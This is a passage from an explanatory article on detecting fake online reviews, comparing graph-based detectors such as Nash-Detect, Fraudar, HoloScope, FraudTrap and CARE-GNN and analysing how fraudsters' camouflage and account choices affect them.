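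The practical effect of a campaign is the change in revenue, calculated with this formula, from before the fakes are posted to after the detector has removed the ones it catches. Suppose a café has 100 genuine reviews averaging 3.6, four of which come from elite accounts and average 3.5. A fraudster posts 50 five-star reviews from new accounts and four from elite ones.

| What the detector catches | Recall | Average afterwards | Elite average afterwards | Practical effect |
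|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 from new accounts | 93% | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.029 |
| The four from elite accounts | 7% | 4.07 | 3.50 | 0.016 |

By this measure, the detector with 7% recall leaves about half as much damage as the one with 93%.

The measure ignores rounding, though. On a site that shows half stars, the café would still display 3.5 in the first case but rise to 4 in the second, and Luca's estimate relied on this rounding. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* also found that customers respond more to changes that are easier to see. They respond differently to a restaurant's average when Elite members have contributed to it, so it is reasonable to give elite accounts extra weight. But the formula in effect assumes that customers work out a separate elite average for themselves, which few would do.

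### Five attacks against five detectors

Dou and colleagues tested the measure on the three Yelp datasets after removing the accounts already labelled fraudulent. On YelpChi they simulated a fraudster using 100 elite accounts to post 450 five-star reviews of 30 businesses in one day. The data did not record Yelp's elite badge, so they counted any account with more than ten reviews as elite.

Four of the five attacks post from elite accounts. IncBP estimates how much suspicion reaches each account through the review graph and uses the least suspicious. IncDS uses the accounts whose reviews form the least dense cluster of links. IncPR uses those with the most ordinary behavioural features. Random selects elite accounts at random. The fifth attack, Singleton, opens a new account for every review.

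The five detectors come from earlier research. GANG was designed to find fake accounts on social networks and passes suspicion along the links between accounts. SpEagle combines the review graph with the features of each review, and Ge and colleagues also used it. fBox uses matrix algebra to pick out small groups of suspicious links. Fraudar looks for unusually dense blocks of links. Prior ranks reviews by behavioural features alone.

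Each detector removed the top 1% of its ranking. The table gives the practical effect that remained on YelpChi.

| Attack | GANG | SpEagle | fBox | Fraudar | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IncBP | 4.89 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| IncDS | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| IncPR | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.07 | 4.91 |
| Random | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Singleton | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

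Four of the detectors barely affected any of the elite attacks. But Fraudar cut IncBP to 1.42 and IncPR to 3.07, probably because both attacks keep returning to the accounts that look safest, building a dense block. It did almost nothing against IncDS, which is designed to evade it, or against Random, which spreads the work over all 100 accounts without planning.

On YelpChi, the elite fakes survived because the detectors ranked ordinary reviews above them, not because the inspection quota was too small. The top 1% came to roughly 600 reviews, so a perfect ranking would have caught all 450 fakes. On YelpZip, the quota did matter. The simulated fraudster posted 9,000 fakes and the top 1% held at most about 6,000 reviews, so about 3,000 fakes would have survived even a perfect ranking.

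The experiment also favoured the attacker. The researchers chose the 100 legitimate elite accounts that Prior rated least suspicious, so Prior was almost bound to miss them.

### Why the elite attacks score so high

The figures in the table appear to be totals for the 30 targets, since the method adds up the effect over all of them. The score of 0.59 for one-review accounts (Singleton) is therefore about 0.02 per business. By the formula, that means a rise of more than half a star in the ordinary average, which is what many sellers pay for. Most of these fakes must also have survived detection. Singleton scores low mainly because new accounts don't count towards the elite average in the formula.

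A score of 4.9 comes to 0.16 per business, or 16% more revenue. The rise in the ordinary average can explain only about 0.02 of this. To account for the rest, the elite average at the typical target would have to rise by about four stars, from all ones to all fives. The most likely explanation is that most of the targets had no elite reviews at first and the program counted the missing average as zero. This would not be surprising, since only 1.4% of YelpChi accounts had more than ten reviews. If the elite average had instead risen from 3.8 to 5, an elite attack would have been worth about three times as much as a Singleton attack, compared with more than eight times as much in the table.

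The same quirk may help explain why catching more fake reviews did little to reduce the damage in the paper's tests. The researchers ran a mixture of attacks and gradually lowered each detector's cut-off so that it flagged more reviews. For GANG, SpEagle, fBox and Prior, the practical effect fell only slightly as recall rose from 0 to 0.8. Part of the reason is that the reviews that were easiest to catch had little effect. Also, if a café has no other elite reviews, one surviving five-star elite review gives it the same elite average as fifteen would, so a detector could remove 14 of the 15 without reducing that part of the damage.

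Recall is a poor guide to damage, as Dou and colleagues argue, and the café example, which has no missing averages, gives the same result. The size of the gap between recall and damage depends on the formula, and this one probably exaggerates it.

### A game between two mixtures

In Nash-Detect, the fraudster and the platform each use a mixture. The fraudster's mixture, p, gives the probability of using each of the five attacks. The platform's mixture, q, gives a weight to each of the five detectors, and a review's suspicion score depends on the weighted sum of their scores. The two sides play a minimax game:

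minimise over q, maximise over p: the sum over all targets of max(0, practical effect)

The platform looks for the weights that minimize the damage when the fraudster responds as harmfully as possible. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its mixture while the other's stays the same.

Adding up the detectors' scores can help even when each detector fails alone. Random leaves 4.9 against each of the five detectors, so a platform would gain nothing by switching from one to another. But a review that several detectors rank in their top 3% might reach the top 1% of the combined list, even though no single detector would have removed it.

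Ranking reviews and removing the top ones produces sudden jumps in the damage, so the researchers couldn't solve the game with the usual calculus. They had a program play it for 50 rounds on each dataset, starting with equal weights on both sides. In each round, the program does the following:

1. For each target, it draws an attack according to p, with an occasional random choice, and posts the fakes.
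2. It scores every review with the current q and removes the fakes in the top 1%.
3. It calculates the practical effect on each target and credits each attack according to how its targets did compared with the average target. Attacks that have earned more credit per target so far become more likely.
4. It divides the damage among the fakes that survived. A surviving fake bears a share of the rise in the ordinary average, and one from an elite account also bears a share of the rise in the elite average. The program then shifts q to give the costliest survivors higher scores.

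The program soon reduced its use of the Singleton attack, which contributed little. The shares of the four elite attacks kept fluctuating, while the detector weights moved smoothly to a stable mixture. Fraudar received a high weight because elite accounts that review the same targets form the dense blocks it detects. The number of fakes that evaded detection did not rise and fall with the damage.

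### Where the learned mixture falls short

To test the learned weights, Dou and colleagues drew new controlled accounts, kept the same targets and repeated the simulated campaigns ten times. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, the learned combination of detectors left less damage on average than any single detector or an equally weighted combination. On YelpZip, Fraudar alone did better. The test set there included more accounts with over 100 reviews, which formed large blocks that Fraudar found easily. The researchers conclude that a platform should train on a wide variety of accounts and products.

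The fraudster in these tests chose among the five attacks with equal probability and did not adapt to the finished detector. The tests therefore measure performance against an average opponent, although the game was meant to prepare for the worst one. The other standard was that the mixture should allow less damage than a single detector does in its worst case. On YelpChi, every detector's worst case was about 4.9, so a mixture could meet that standard and still allow a lot of damage.

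A fraudster could also use an attack that isn't one of the five. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and tested how much the result depended on the full set by removing one attack or one detector at a time. The mixture still beat the worst case each time, and also when the fake reviews were posted over five or fifteen days instead of one and mixed four-star with five-star ratings. But fifteen days is short compared with the campaigns of more than a year in the Google Play data. According to *Nash Detect*, the researchers' code page, none of the detectors uses review text or a deep neural network.

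Nash-Detect was trained on promotion, in which fake reviews raise a rating. It again beat the worst case against one-star fakes meant to lower a rating, but a platform needs a separate set of weights for these and has to know which kind of campaign it faces. The researchers suggest telling the two apart by context, such as a recent run of bad reviews.

A bigger problem is that the formula ignores genuine reviews flagged by mistake. The researchers assume that inspectors check the top 1% carefully and delete only fakes. Inspectors could not do this from the text alone, and on a site such as Yelp, where software hides reviews automatically, the formula would have to include false alarms. Removing more than 1% reduced the practical effect further, and at 10% or 15% it sometimes fell below zero, but inspectors would then have to check thousands of genuine reviews.

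The fraudster's effect also depends on who counts as elite. The 0.036 weight comes from research on Yelp's elite badge, and Dou and colleagues applied it to anyone with more than ten reviews. When they lowered the threshold to between three and five reviews, as many as 14% of accounts counted as elite, and the fraudster's 100 accounts had less effect.

Reviewers might keep their influence after losing a badge. The University at Buffalo's *Why demoted Yelp reviewers still matter* (2024) describes research on reviewers who had lost Elite status. Their reviews got worse, but readers still valued them highly because Yelp shows the years in which someone held the badge. A fraudster who takes over a lapsed Elite account would probably keep some of readers' trust.

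### Changing the detector as the attack changes

*A New Dynamically Changing Attack on Review Fraud Systems* (Zhang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of accounts as the core of the attack. Its attack, SockAttack, divides reviews among the accounts the fraudster controls to avoid detection, and changes the division as the campaign goes on. The proposed defence is an ensemble of detectors that also changes over time.

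A changing ensemble could make trial and error less useful to a fraudster, because a test would show only what passed that week. But the platform still needs at least one detector that catches the attack. On YelpChi, no schedule for switching among the five detectors would have stopped the Random attack.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a more general version of the game for welfare claims and credit applications. In their model, the auditor announces a policy and the applicants settle on the responses that are worst for the auditor. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy, even when the audit budget is limited. These audits can verify a claim and punish a false one. A review site often can't establish whether a customer ate at a café, so its audits are less useful.

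### Judging detection by the harm it prevents

Since 2024, economists have measured harm from fake reviews more fully than the Nash-Detect formula does. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models Amazon shoppers who judge quality from reviews and from how much they trust those reviews. Its simulations indicate that fake reviews make consumers worse off, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harm the platform. Most of the loss to consumers comes from buying worse products. Mistrust of ratings also leads to bad purchases, but it makes sellers compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from those purchases.

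Nash-Detect tries to limit the target's revenue, but that is only part of the damage. A fake review that wins a customer from an equally good café costs the rival a sale but hardly hurts the customer, while one that sells a faulty charger hurts both the rival and the customer. Complaints may be a better sign of harm to buyers than revenue. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM on the study of Amazon sellers in Facebook groups, fake reviews led to a 70% increase in one-star reviews from dissatisfied buyers.

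*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* measures bad purchases directly, through an experiment in which 10,000 people in Britain each chose among five products at the same price on a mock Amazon-like site. One product was worse than the others and one was better, so the researchers knew which choices were mistakes. A detector could be scored by how many such mistakes it prevents.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for simulated merchants who may exaggerate in their product listings. It measures how many buyers choose something they would have rejected had they known the facts, and what share of sales honest merchants lose through false complaints. Nash-Detect sets this second loss to zero.

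Platforms may not want to minimise that harm. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the model by Gandhi and colleagues shows that quietly removing fakes, as Amazon does now, costs the platform more short-run revenue than the other policies. The platform loses the sales that the fakes brought in, and customers who don't know about the removals trust the ratings no more than before. The most profitable policy would be to persuade the public that enforcement is strict while blocking just enough fakes to make this believable.

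Amazon bears the loss from fraudulent orders itself, and it already considers the money at stake when deciding which orders to inspect. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in production at Amazon that combines several risk scores into a probability of fraud, then weighs it against the order's price, the profit margin, the cost of an investigation and the cost of annoying an honest customer. With invented figures of a 10% margin, $5 for an investigation and $20 for annoying a customer, the formula sends a $500 order to an investigator if the probability of fraud is above 14%, and a $20 order only if it is above 68%. A review site could replace the price with the likely damage from a review, and inspect an elite account's review at a lower level of suspicion than a newcomer's.

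When it updates, FraudFox also gives more weight to past cases near the threshold for inspection, because fraudsters tend to gather just below it. A review site that inspected elite accounts more readily could expect fraudsters to gather just below its threshold too.

A count of catches also doesn't show which types of fraud a detector misses. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) compared programs that pick out suspicious bookkeeping entries for a limited number of checks. The program that found the most anomalies in 1,000 checks first reached one type at the 4,641st entry on its list, whereas two programs with low precision found all eight types within 1,400 entries. The equivalent risk for a review site is a detector that finds many one-review accounts but no elite ones.

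Another approach is to start with the distortion in a product's ratings and then look for the accounts behind it. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) measure how far a batch of ratings departs from the product's history and subtract the difference that chance alone would produce. They add the result to the score of every account that posted in the batch. An account that posts in many distorted batches gets a high score, even if each of its reviews looks normal.

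They tested this on Amazon reviews by changing six of the 30 ratings in a batch to five stars and assigning the changed reviews to invented accounts. When each invented account had eight such reviews, its score was higher than that of an identical account in the unaltered data about 74% of the time. But to find half of the invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones, staff would have had to open 5,144 accounts. Ranking accounts by number of reviews instead would have cut this to 907, because few shoppers in the data had as many as eight. The method also misses accounts that a fraudster uses only once.

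## Can genuine-looking reviews of other products hide a fraud group?

A fraudster who chooses believable ratings and dates still needs accounts to post from. Suppose 20 sellers each order 50 reviews and the fraudster controls 50 accounts. Each account must then review all 20 products. These 1,000 reviews are links in the review graph, and they form a dense block of accounts and products. The block's density, the share of possible links that exist, is 100%.

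A fraudster could avoid the block by using each account only once, but would then need 1,000 accounts instead of 50. Reusing accounts creates the block but keeps the price of a fake review low.

Real sellers leave this pattern too. Sherry He and colleagues, who had identified Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers on Facebook, also used a program to sort about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without any labels. Two clusters held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those their trained classifier flagged as buying fake reviews. The two methods would agree to some extent anyway, because both used features of the review graph.

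Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, searched for recruited reviewers using only public data. They recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently, and 87 of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews belonged to products advertised in Facebook recruitment groups. They estimate that about one in eight of Amazon's verified five-star reviews belongs to coordinated recruitment structures. That estimate would be too high if the method also flagged many ordinary shoppers, and the 92.2% doesn't measure how often that happens.

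### Three disguises for the accounts

Many graph methods look for a group with dense links inside it and few links to the rest of the graph. A fraudster can easily add outside links. If each account in the example also reviews 180 unrelated products, 90% of its links lead out of the group.

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, modelled three disguises of this kind:

- The accounts review other products at random.
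- The accounts favour popular products, as real customers do.
- The fraudster takes over accounts from real people, whose earlier reviews are genuine.

The fraudster in this model knows the whole review graph and how the detector works, and can add any number of reviews of non-target products, but can't remove the reviews that customers paid for.

The earlier paper *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) tested only part of this problem, using simulated fake followers on Twitter. Each one followed half of the paying customers and up to an equal number of randomly chosen honest accounts. The fBox detector found all the customers and more than 80% of the fake followers. The paper did not test it on customers who also had honest followers, although most sellers have honest reviewers.

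### How Fraudar scores a group

Fraudar, which Hooi and colleagues built to resist these disguises, gives any group of accounts and products a suspiciousness score:

score = total weight of the reviews inside the group ÷ (accounts in the group + products in the group)

weight of a review = 1 ÷ ln(all reviews of that product + 5)

Dividing by the group's size keeps the whole site from scoring highest just because it contains the most reviews. Density alone would also be a poor measure, because one account and the one product it reviewed form a block that is 100% dense.

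A review's weight falls as its product becomes more popular, since many customers naturally review the same bestsellers. It falls slowly, from 0.21 for a product with 100 reviews to 0.11 for one with 10,000. If the weight were one divided by the number of reviews, a product's only review would count as much as all the reviews of a bestseller together, and the method would pick out products with a single review. The 5 in the formula keeps the weights from varying too much among products with few reviews.

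In the example, each target has 50 reviews, all of them fake. Each review therefore weighs 1 ÷ ln(55), or 0.2495, and the 1,000 reviews weigh 249.5 in total. The group has 50 accounts and 20 products, so its score is 249.5 ÷ 70, or 3.56.

If each account now adds 20 camouflage reviews of other products, the group still has 70 members and 1,000 reviews inside it. The targets still have 50 reviews each, so the weights stay the same and the score is still 3.56. The same argument proves the general case, because camouflage adds links only between controlled accounts and products outside the group, and the group's score doesn't depend on those links.

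The proof would fail if a review's weight depended on how active the reviewer was. For example, if each review had a weight of 1 ÷ ln(all reviews by that account + 5), the group would score 4.44 without camouflage, 3.75 with 20 extra reviews per account and 2.68 with 180. The fraudster decides how many reviews an account posts, but has much less control over how many honest people review a target.

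Camouflage can even raise the group's score. If all 50 accounts review the same 20 bestsellers, each of which has 10,000 reviews, they form a second block with those products. Adding the bestsellers to the group raises its score from 3.56 to 3.98. Fraudar would then be more likely to find the accounts, but it would also flag the 20 honest products.

### Finding the group without trying them all

A site with thousands of accounts has too many possible groups to score one by one, so Fraudar starts with every account and product on the site. It repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes the least weight to the remaining group, and records the group's score after each removal. When nothing is left, it returns the group that had the highest score.

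Each controlled account in the example contributes 20 × 0.2495, or about 5.0, and each target contributes about 12.5. A shopper who has reviewed five products contributes at most 2.8, even if nobody else has reviewed those products, so Fraudar would remove that shopper long before it removed anything from the block.

This shortcut may miss the best group, but the group it returns always scores at least half as much. The proof, which adapts one by the computer scientist Moses Charikar, has four steps:

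1. Call the best group's score s. Every member of that group must contribute at least s, because removing a member that contributed less would raise the average.
2. Consider the moment when Fraudar is about to remove a member of the best group for the first time. The whole best group is still present, so this member still contributes at least s.
3. Fraudar always removes the smallest contributor, so everyone else still present must also contribute at least s.
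4. Adding up all the contributions counts each review twice, once for its account and once for its product. The total weight is therefore at least half of s for each member present, and so the score at that moment is at least s ÷ 2.

### How much fraud can stay hidden

The one-half guarantee also limits how much fraud the site can contain. Once Fraudar has returned a group, no group anywhere can score more than twice as much. Hooi and colleagues turned this into a limit on the number of fake reviews that a group can post without detection:

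fake reviews ≤ 2 × (controlled accounts + targets) × returned score × ln(controlled accounts ÷ λ + 5)

Here at least a share λ (lambda) of each target's reviews are fake. The limit needs this assumption because reviews of popular products weigh less. For example, 50 accounts can give a target at most 50 fake reviews. If at least half of the target's reviews are fake, it has at most 100 reviews in total, so each fake review weighs at least 1 ÷ ln(105).

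Hooi and colleagues set λ at one half, arguing that a seller who buys a much smaller share of its reviews gains little. The café that wanted to go from 3.6 to 4.0 stars needed to buy about 29%. Using that figure for λ loosens the limit by only about 12%, because λ appears inside a logarithm.

On a collection of TripAdvisor hotel reviews, they report that a group of 50 accounts must stay below 2% density to avoid detection, whether it serves 100 targets or 1,000. At 2%, each target gets only one fake review on average.

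The published formula seems to allow more than this. The collection has about 90,000 reviews, written by 82,000 accounts about 2,000 hotels. Since no hotel can have more than 82,000 reviewers, each review has a weight of at least 0.088, and the whole collection has a score of at least 0.095. For 50 accounts and 100 targets, the limit is therefore at least about 130 fake reviews, or 2.6%. The true limit would be higher, since the average hotel has only 45 reviews. But even at three times the published density, each target would get only three fake reviews.

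The limit is strict because TripAdvisor's honest reviewers have few products in common. They average 1.1 reviews each in this collection, so almost any group that shares several products stands out. Amazon had the loosest limit of the four collections that Hooi and colleagues tested. They found that a site's densest honest blocks affect the limit more than its overall density does, because those blocks determine the score the detector returns.

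### Tests on planted and real fraud

To measure accuracy, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 targets to an extract of Amazon reviews with 2,000 accounts and 2,000 products. They tested the attack without camouflage and with each of the three disguises. In the random and popular-product versions, each account wrote as many camouflage reviews as paid ones.

They scored the results with the F-measure, which combines recall and precision and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Fraudar scored above 0.95 in all four versions once the planted block was at least 4% dense, meaning each account reviewed about eight targets. SpokEn, an older detector based on matrix algebra, reached its best score of 0.9 only when the block was more than 6% dense and had no camouflage.

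The extract contained few honest reviews that could conceal the planted fraud, though. At the density the researchers give, it held only about 2,400 reviews, or 1.2 per account. A fraud block with 4% density adds another 1,600, which makes two fake reviews for every three honest ones. Few real sites have such a high proportion of fakes.

Camouflage aimed at popular products made sparse blocks of fraudulent reviews easier to find. In another test, Hooi and colleagues also linked honest accounts to the targets, at half the density of the fraudulent links, and Fraudar did about as well as before.

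The largest test in the Fraudar paper used real Twitter data from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. Fraudar returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts that was 68% dense, so the average follower in the block followed about 2,900 of those accounts.

The researchers drew 125 accounts at random from each side of the block and mixed them with 200 accounts that Fraudar had not flagged. The labellers didn't know which accounts Fraudar had flagged, and judged them all by their profiles and tweets, which Fraudar had not used.

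| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 40% |
| Unflagged accounts with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Unflagged accounts chosen at random | 12% |

Among the followers whose tweets the researchers could still read, 62% had advertised one of two known services for buying followers. The accounts were still up seven years after the data were collected, so Twitter had either missed them or tolerated them. But 43% of the followers were labelled as having no clear signs of fraud. A block this large and dense is also about the easiest kind to detect, and the fraudsters who made it had evidently not tried to spread out their links.

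### Spreading the work over more accounts

Besides using camouflage, a fraudster could avoid Fraudar by spreading the same 1,000 paid reviews over more accounts. In the table, every target still gets 50 reviews, all fake, and each account picks its targets at random. The overlap between two targets is the number of accounts that reviewed both, divided by the number that reviewed at least one.

| Controlled accounts | Targets per account | Density | Fraudar score | Average overlap of two targets |
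|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 100% | 3.56 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 2.08 | 31% |
| 200 | 5 | 25% | 1.13 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.24 | 0% |

Spreading paid reviews across more accounts works because each new account makes the group larger without adding any paid reviews. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a campaign on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo that used three million accounts to follow only 20 customers. Even if every account had followed all 20, the campaign would have scored 1.34 under Fraudar's formula, well below the 3.56 of the 50-account block.

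*HoloScope* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) tries to catch sparser groups by weighting each product according to the share of its reviews that the suspected group wrote. A product has a weight of 1 if the group wrote all of its reviews and 0.18 if it wrote half. For a bestseller, where the group's share is tiny, the weight is close to 0.03. The detector therefore largely ignores bestsellers that the group reviewed as camouflage.

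HoloScope also uses ratings and timing. It looks for steep rises and sudden falls in the number of reviews a product receives, which forces a fraudster to take longer. Suppose an honest product's weekly review count never changes by more than one from one week to the next. The quickest way to post 100 fakes within that limit is to build up to ten a week and come down again, which takes 20 weeks, and 400 fakes would take 40 weeks.

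Liu and colleagues planted 200 fake ratings on each of 200 products and varied the number of accounts from 200 to 20,000. On Yelp data, HoloScope still identified the accounts with an F-measure above 0.9 when there were 14,000, or about three fake ratings per account. M-Zoom, another dense-block detector, needed a density of 25%, or 800 accounts with 50 fake ratings each.

However, the test suited HoloScope because the planted ratings arrived in surges and made up most of each target's reviews. Each target had at most 100 earlier reviews, so at least two-thirds of its reviews were fake. The café that reached 4.0 stars with 29% fake reviews would have a weight of only 0.08 if HoloScope relied solely on its reviewer comparison.

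Ban and colleagues' FraudTrap links products to one another according to the overlap in the last column of the table, instead of searching for a block of accounts and products. With 200 accounts, any two targets share ten or eleven reviewers, whereas two obscure honest products usually share none. FraudTrap then groups products by their strongest few links. Camouflage hardly affects these links, because even if all 50 of a target's reviewers also reviewed a bestseller with 10,000 reviews, the two products would overlap by only 0.5%.

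When each planted account reviewed only 10% of the targets, FraudTrap had an F-measure of 0.97, while Fraudar's accuracy had fallen sharply. FraudTrap's advantage was much smaller on Yelp data. Its AUC was 0.78 on YelpZip, against 0.75 for Fraudar, and both scored 0.99 on YelpChi.

We can learn little about fraud from those Yelp results, because Ban and colleagues called a restaurant fraudulent if Yelp had filtered more than 40 of its reviews. At Yelp's usual filtering rate, a restaurant with about 300 reviews would pass that threshold without buying any, so a detector could score well by picking out popular restaurants.

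A stricter kind of search looks for small blocks of accounts and products in which almost every possible review exists. *On the Efficient Discovery of Maximum k-Defective Biclique* (2025) planted a block of 500 accounts and 500 products, joined by 10,000 fake reviews, and added 10,000 camouflage reviews. Only 4% of the possible reviews in the planted block existed, but a search for the largest block missing at most two reviews had a higher F-measure than Fraudar. Such a search finds small groups of accounts that happened to review the same targets, and these groups are rarer when the fraudster has more accounts.

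### Targets with many honest customers

Fake reviews of a popular product weigh less in Fraudar's score, so a group that serves well-known sellers looks less suspicious than one that serves unknown sellers. If the 20 targets in the example each had 50 honest reviews on top of the 50 fake ones, the group's score would fall from 3.56 to 3.07. With 450 honest reviews each it would be 2.30, and with 4,950 it would be 1.68.

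*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) calls this passive camouflage because the links come from honest users who happen to connect to a fraudster's targets. The fraudster can get it without posting anything, by accepting orders from established sellers. But an established seller needs more fake reviews to move its average rating, which adds links to the block.

### Sites where honest customers form blocks

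Fraudar returns the group it scores as most suspicious, but that group may be honest. The beer-review site BeerAdvocate averages about 40 reviews per user in the data that Liu and colleagues used, and its keenest users review many of the same beers. Suppose 300 enthusiasts have each reviewed 100 of the same 200 beers, and each beer has 1,000 reviews in total. Fraudar would give these users and beers a score of 8.7, more than twice the score of the 50 controlled accounts and their targets.

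*Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) shows that the group Fraudar returns always scores at least half the maximum. Fraudar is therefore certain to return at least one fraudulent member if the best fraudulent group scores more than twice as much as any honest group. But it can still miss a dense fraud group. Each enthusiast contributes about 14.5 to the beer group, and each controlled account contributes 5.0 to its own. Since 5.0 is less than half of 14.5, Fraudar would return no controlled accounts, provided they had not reviewed the same beers as the enthusiasts.

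An analyst could remove the enthusiasts and run Fraudar again, but would first have to recognise that they were honest. HoloScope avoids some of this work. Other customers also review popular beers, so the enthusiasts write only a small share of each beer's reviews, and HoloScope takes away most of their group's weight. When Liu and colleagues planted fraud in the BeerAdvocate data, the version of HoloScope that used only links stayed accurate at low densities. The other detectors, including Fraudar, quickly lost accuracy once the planted block was less than 70% dense.

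Searching at several densities is another option. *Optimal (α,β)-Dense Subgraph Search in Bipartite Graphs* (2025) notes that fraud groups in financial networks may vary widely in density. Its method lets an analyst set separate requirements for the two sides of the graph, and was built to answer many such searches quickly as the graph changes. *Dupin* (2025) addresses search speed on graphs with billions of links at Grab, a delivery and payments company. It also warns that a fixed density measure works less well as fraud diversifies, and gives the example of weighting links by the money involved to expose people who abuse coupons or rebates together.

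### Starting from one suspicious account

If a platform already suspects an account, perhaps because of a complaint, it could search outward from that account until it finds a dense block, instead of searching the whole site. Camouflage makes this harder because most of the account's links may lead to honest products, and from there to thousands of honest customers.

In October 2026, Kapralov, Łącki and colleagues proved in *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* that a program can find a fraud group however many camouflage links its accounts add. The number of links the program has to read depends on the size of the group, not the size of the site. An earlier local algorithm had a guarantee that weakened as the accounts added camouflage.

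The guarantee is still loose. The block is guaranteed to have only a fixed fraction of the hidden group's density, and that fraction is always below one-fifteenth. The number of accounts and products the program returns may also be around the square of the group's size, and Kapralov and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can do much better.

They also measure density differently from Fraudar, dividing the number of links by √(accounts × products). The 50 accounts and 20 targets score 31.6, but a single product with 1,000 reviewers gets the same score. The program could therefore return an ordinary bestseller with its customers and still satisfy the guarantee. When designing Fraudar, Hooi and colleagues rejected this measure for that reason. With Fraudar's formula, and every review weighted equally, one product and its reviewers always score below 1.

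### Accounts that review once

None of these changes helps when every controlled account reviews a single target. In the last row of the table, the overlap between targets is zero and the Fraudar score is 0.24, below the 0.36 for an honest product with five customers who have never reviewed anything else. When FraudTrap searches Amazon data, it drops accounts with fewer than three reviews in a suspicious group, to avoid accusing shoppers who bought a few of the targets by chance.

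New accounts may still have something in common other than the products they target. Ban and colleagues applied FraudTrap to 26,000 registrations at a large online shop, about 10,000 of them fraudulent, and linked each new account to its network address range or the first digits of its phone number instead of to products. FraudTrap's AUC was 0.77 with addresses and 0.90 with phone numbers, slightly ahead of Fraudar's 0.75 and 0.87. In the address data, it found a group of 75 fraudulent accounts that all the other detectors had missed.

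## Do graph neural networks see through camouflage?

Fraudar uses a scoring formula written by its designers, whereas a graph neural network (GNN) learns its formula from labelled examples. A GNN scores each item in a graph by combining the item's own features with those of its neighbours, so it can use behaviour and links together. This can also help a fraudster, because honest neighbours make a fake item look more honest.

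Suppose a restaurant gets 20 reviews in a month and four of them are fake. Judged on metadata alone, each fake scores 0.9 for suspicion and each genuine review scores 0.1. The graph links all reviews of the same restaurant in the same month, so each of the 20 is a neighbour of the other 19. The simplest kind of GNN replaces a review's score with the average of its own score and its neighbours':

(4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.1) ÷ 20 = 0.26

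Every review now scores 0.26, whether fake or genuine. A real network averages many features and learns how to weight them, but no weighting can restore a difference that the averaging has removed. Some designs avoid part of the problem. For example, GraphSAGE, a widely used general-purpose GNN, can keep a review's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features.

Dou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of camouflage in their 2020 graph study. Feature camouflage changes the recorded facts about the fake item. For example, a fraudster may post less often, or add special characters to a review so that a text detector misses it. Relation camouflage links the item to genuine neighbours in the graph, as when a fraudster posts ordinary reviews or connects to reputable users.

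### How CARE-GNN chooses neighbours

Dou and colleagues built CARE-GNN (short for "camouflage-resistant GNN") to ignore the neighbours that dilute suspicion. On the Yelp data it works on reviews, and it treats the three types of link separately: same author, same product and month, and same product and stars. Training repeats these steps:

1. A small network predicts from a review's own features whether the review is fake. It learns directly from the labels. Two reviews count as similar if their predictions are close.
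2. For each type of link, the program ranks a review's neighbours by similarity and keeps only the top share, p. At first it keeps half.
3. After each pass through the training data, the program checks how far the fake reviews' predictions are, on average, from those of the neighbours it kept. If the distance has not grown since the last pass, it raises p by two percentage points. If the distance has grown, it lowers p by the same amount. It fixes p once the rises and falls over about ten passes nearly cancel out.
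4. The program averages the remaining neighbours for each type of link, multiplies each average by that type's p and adds the results to the review's own representation. A classifier then gives the verdict.

In the restaurant example, keeping the nine most similar neighbours would give each fake review a score of 0.42, since three of the nine would be fake. Keeping only three would raise the score to 0.90. Genuine reviews would score 0.10 either way. The best share of neighbours to keep depends on how many reviews are fake, so the program adjusts it.

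The similarity measure needs labels because raw features barely distinguish good neighbours from bad. Reviews by the same author had an average feature similarity of 0.83, and reviews of the same product in the same month had 0.79. But by the researchers' calculation, 90% of same-author links joined reviews with matching labels, compared with 5% of same-month links.

But the filter still depends on each review's own features. If one of the four fakes had metadata convincing enough to score 0.1, the filter would keep genuine reviews as its neighbours, and its final score would also be 0.1. So CARE-GNN can resist relation camouflage only when feature camouflage is incomplete.

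The table shows AUCs for the models Dou and colleagues compared, each trained on 40% of the labels. GCN is a plain GNN that averages over all neighbours. GraphConsis is an earlier fraud detector that picks neighbours by their raw features.

| Model | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.525 | 0.743 |
| GraphConsis | 0.621 | 0.855 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.757 | 0.897 |

With only 5% of the labels, CARE-GNN still reached 0.713 on Yelp and 0.895 on Amazon. The researchers reported each model's best result on the test data, so all of these figures are somewhat inflated. On Amazon, the small network from step 1 did about as well alone as the full model, so the links added little there.

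### What 5% agreement can prove

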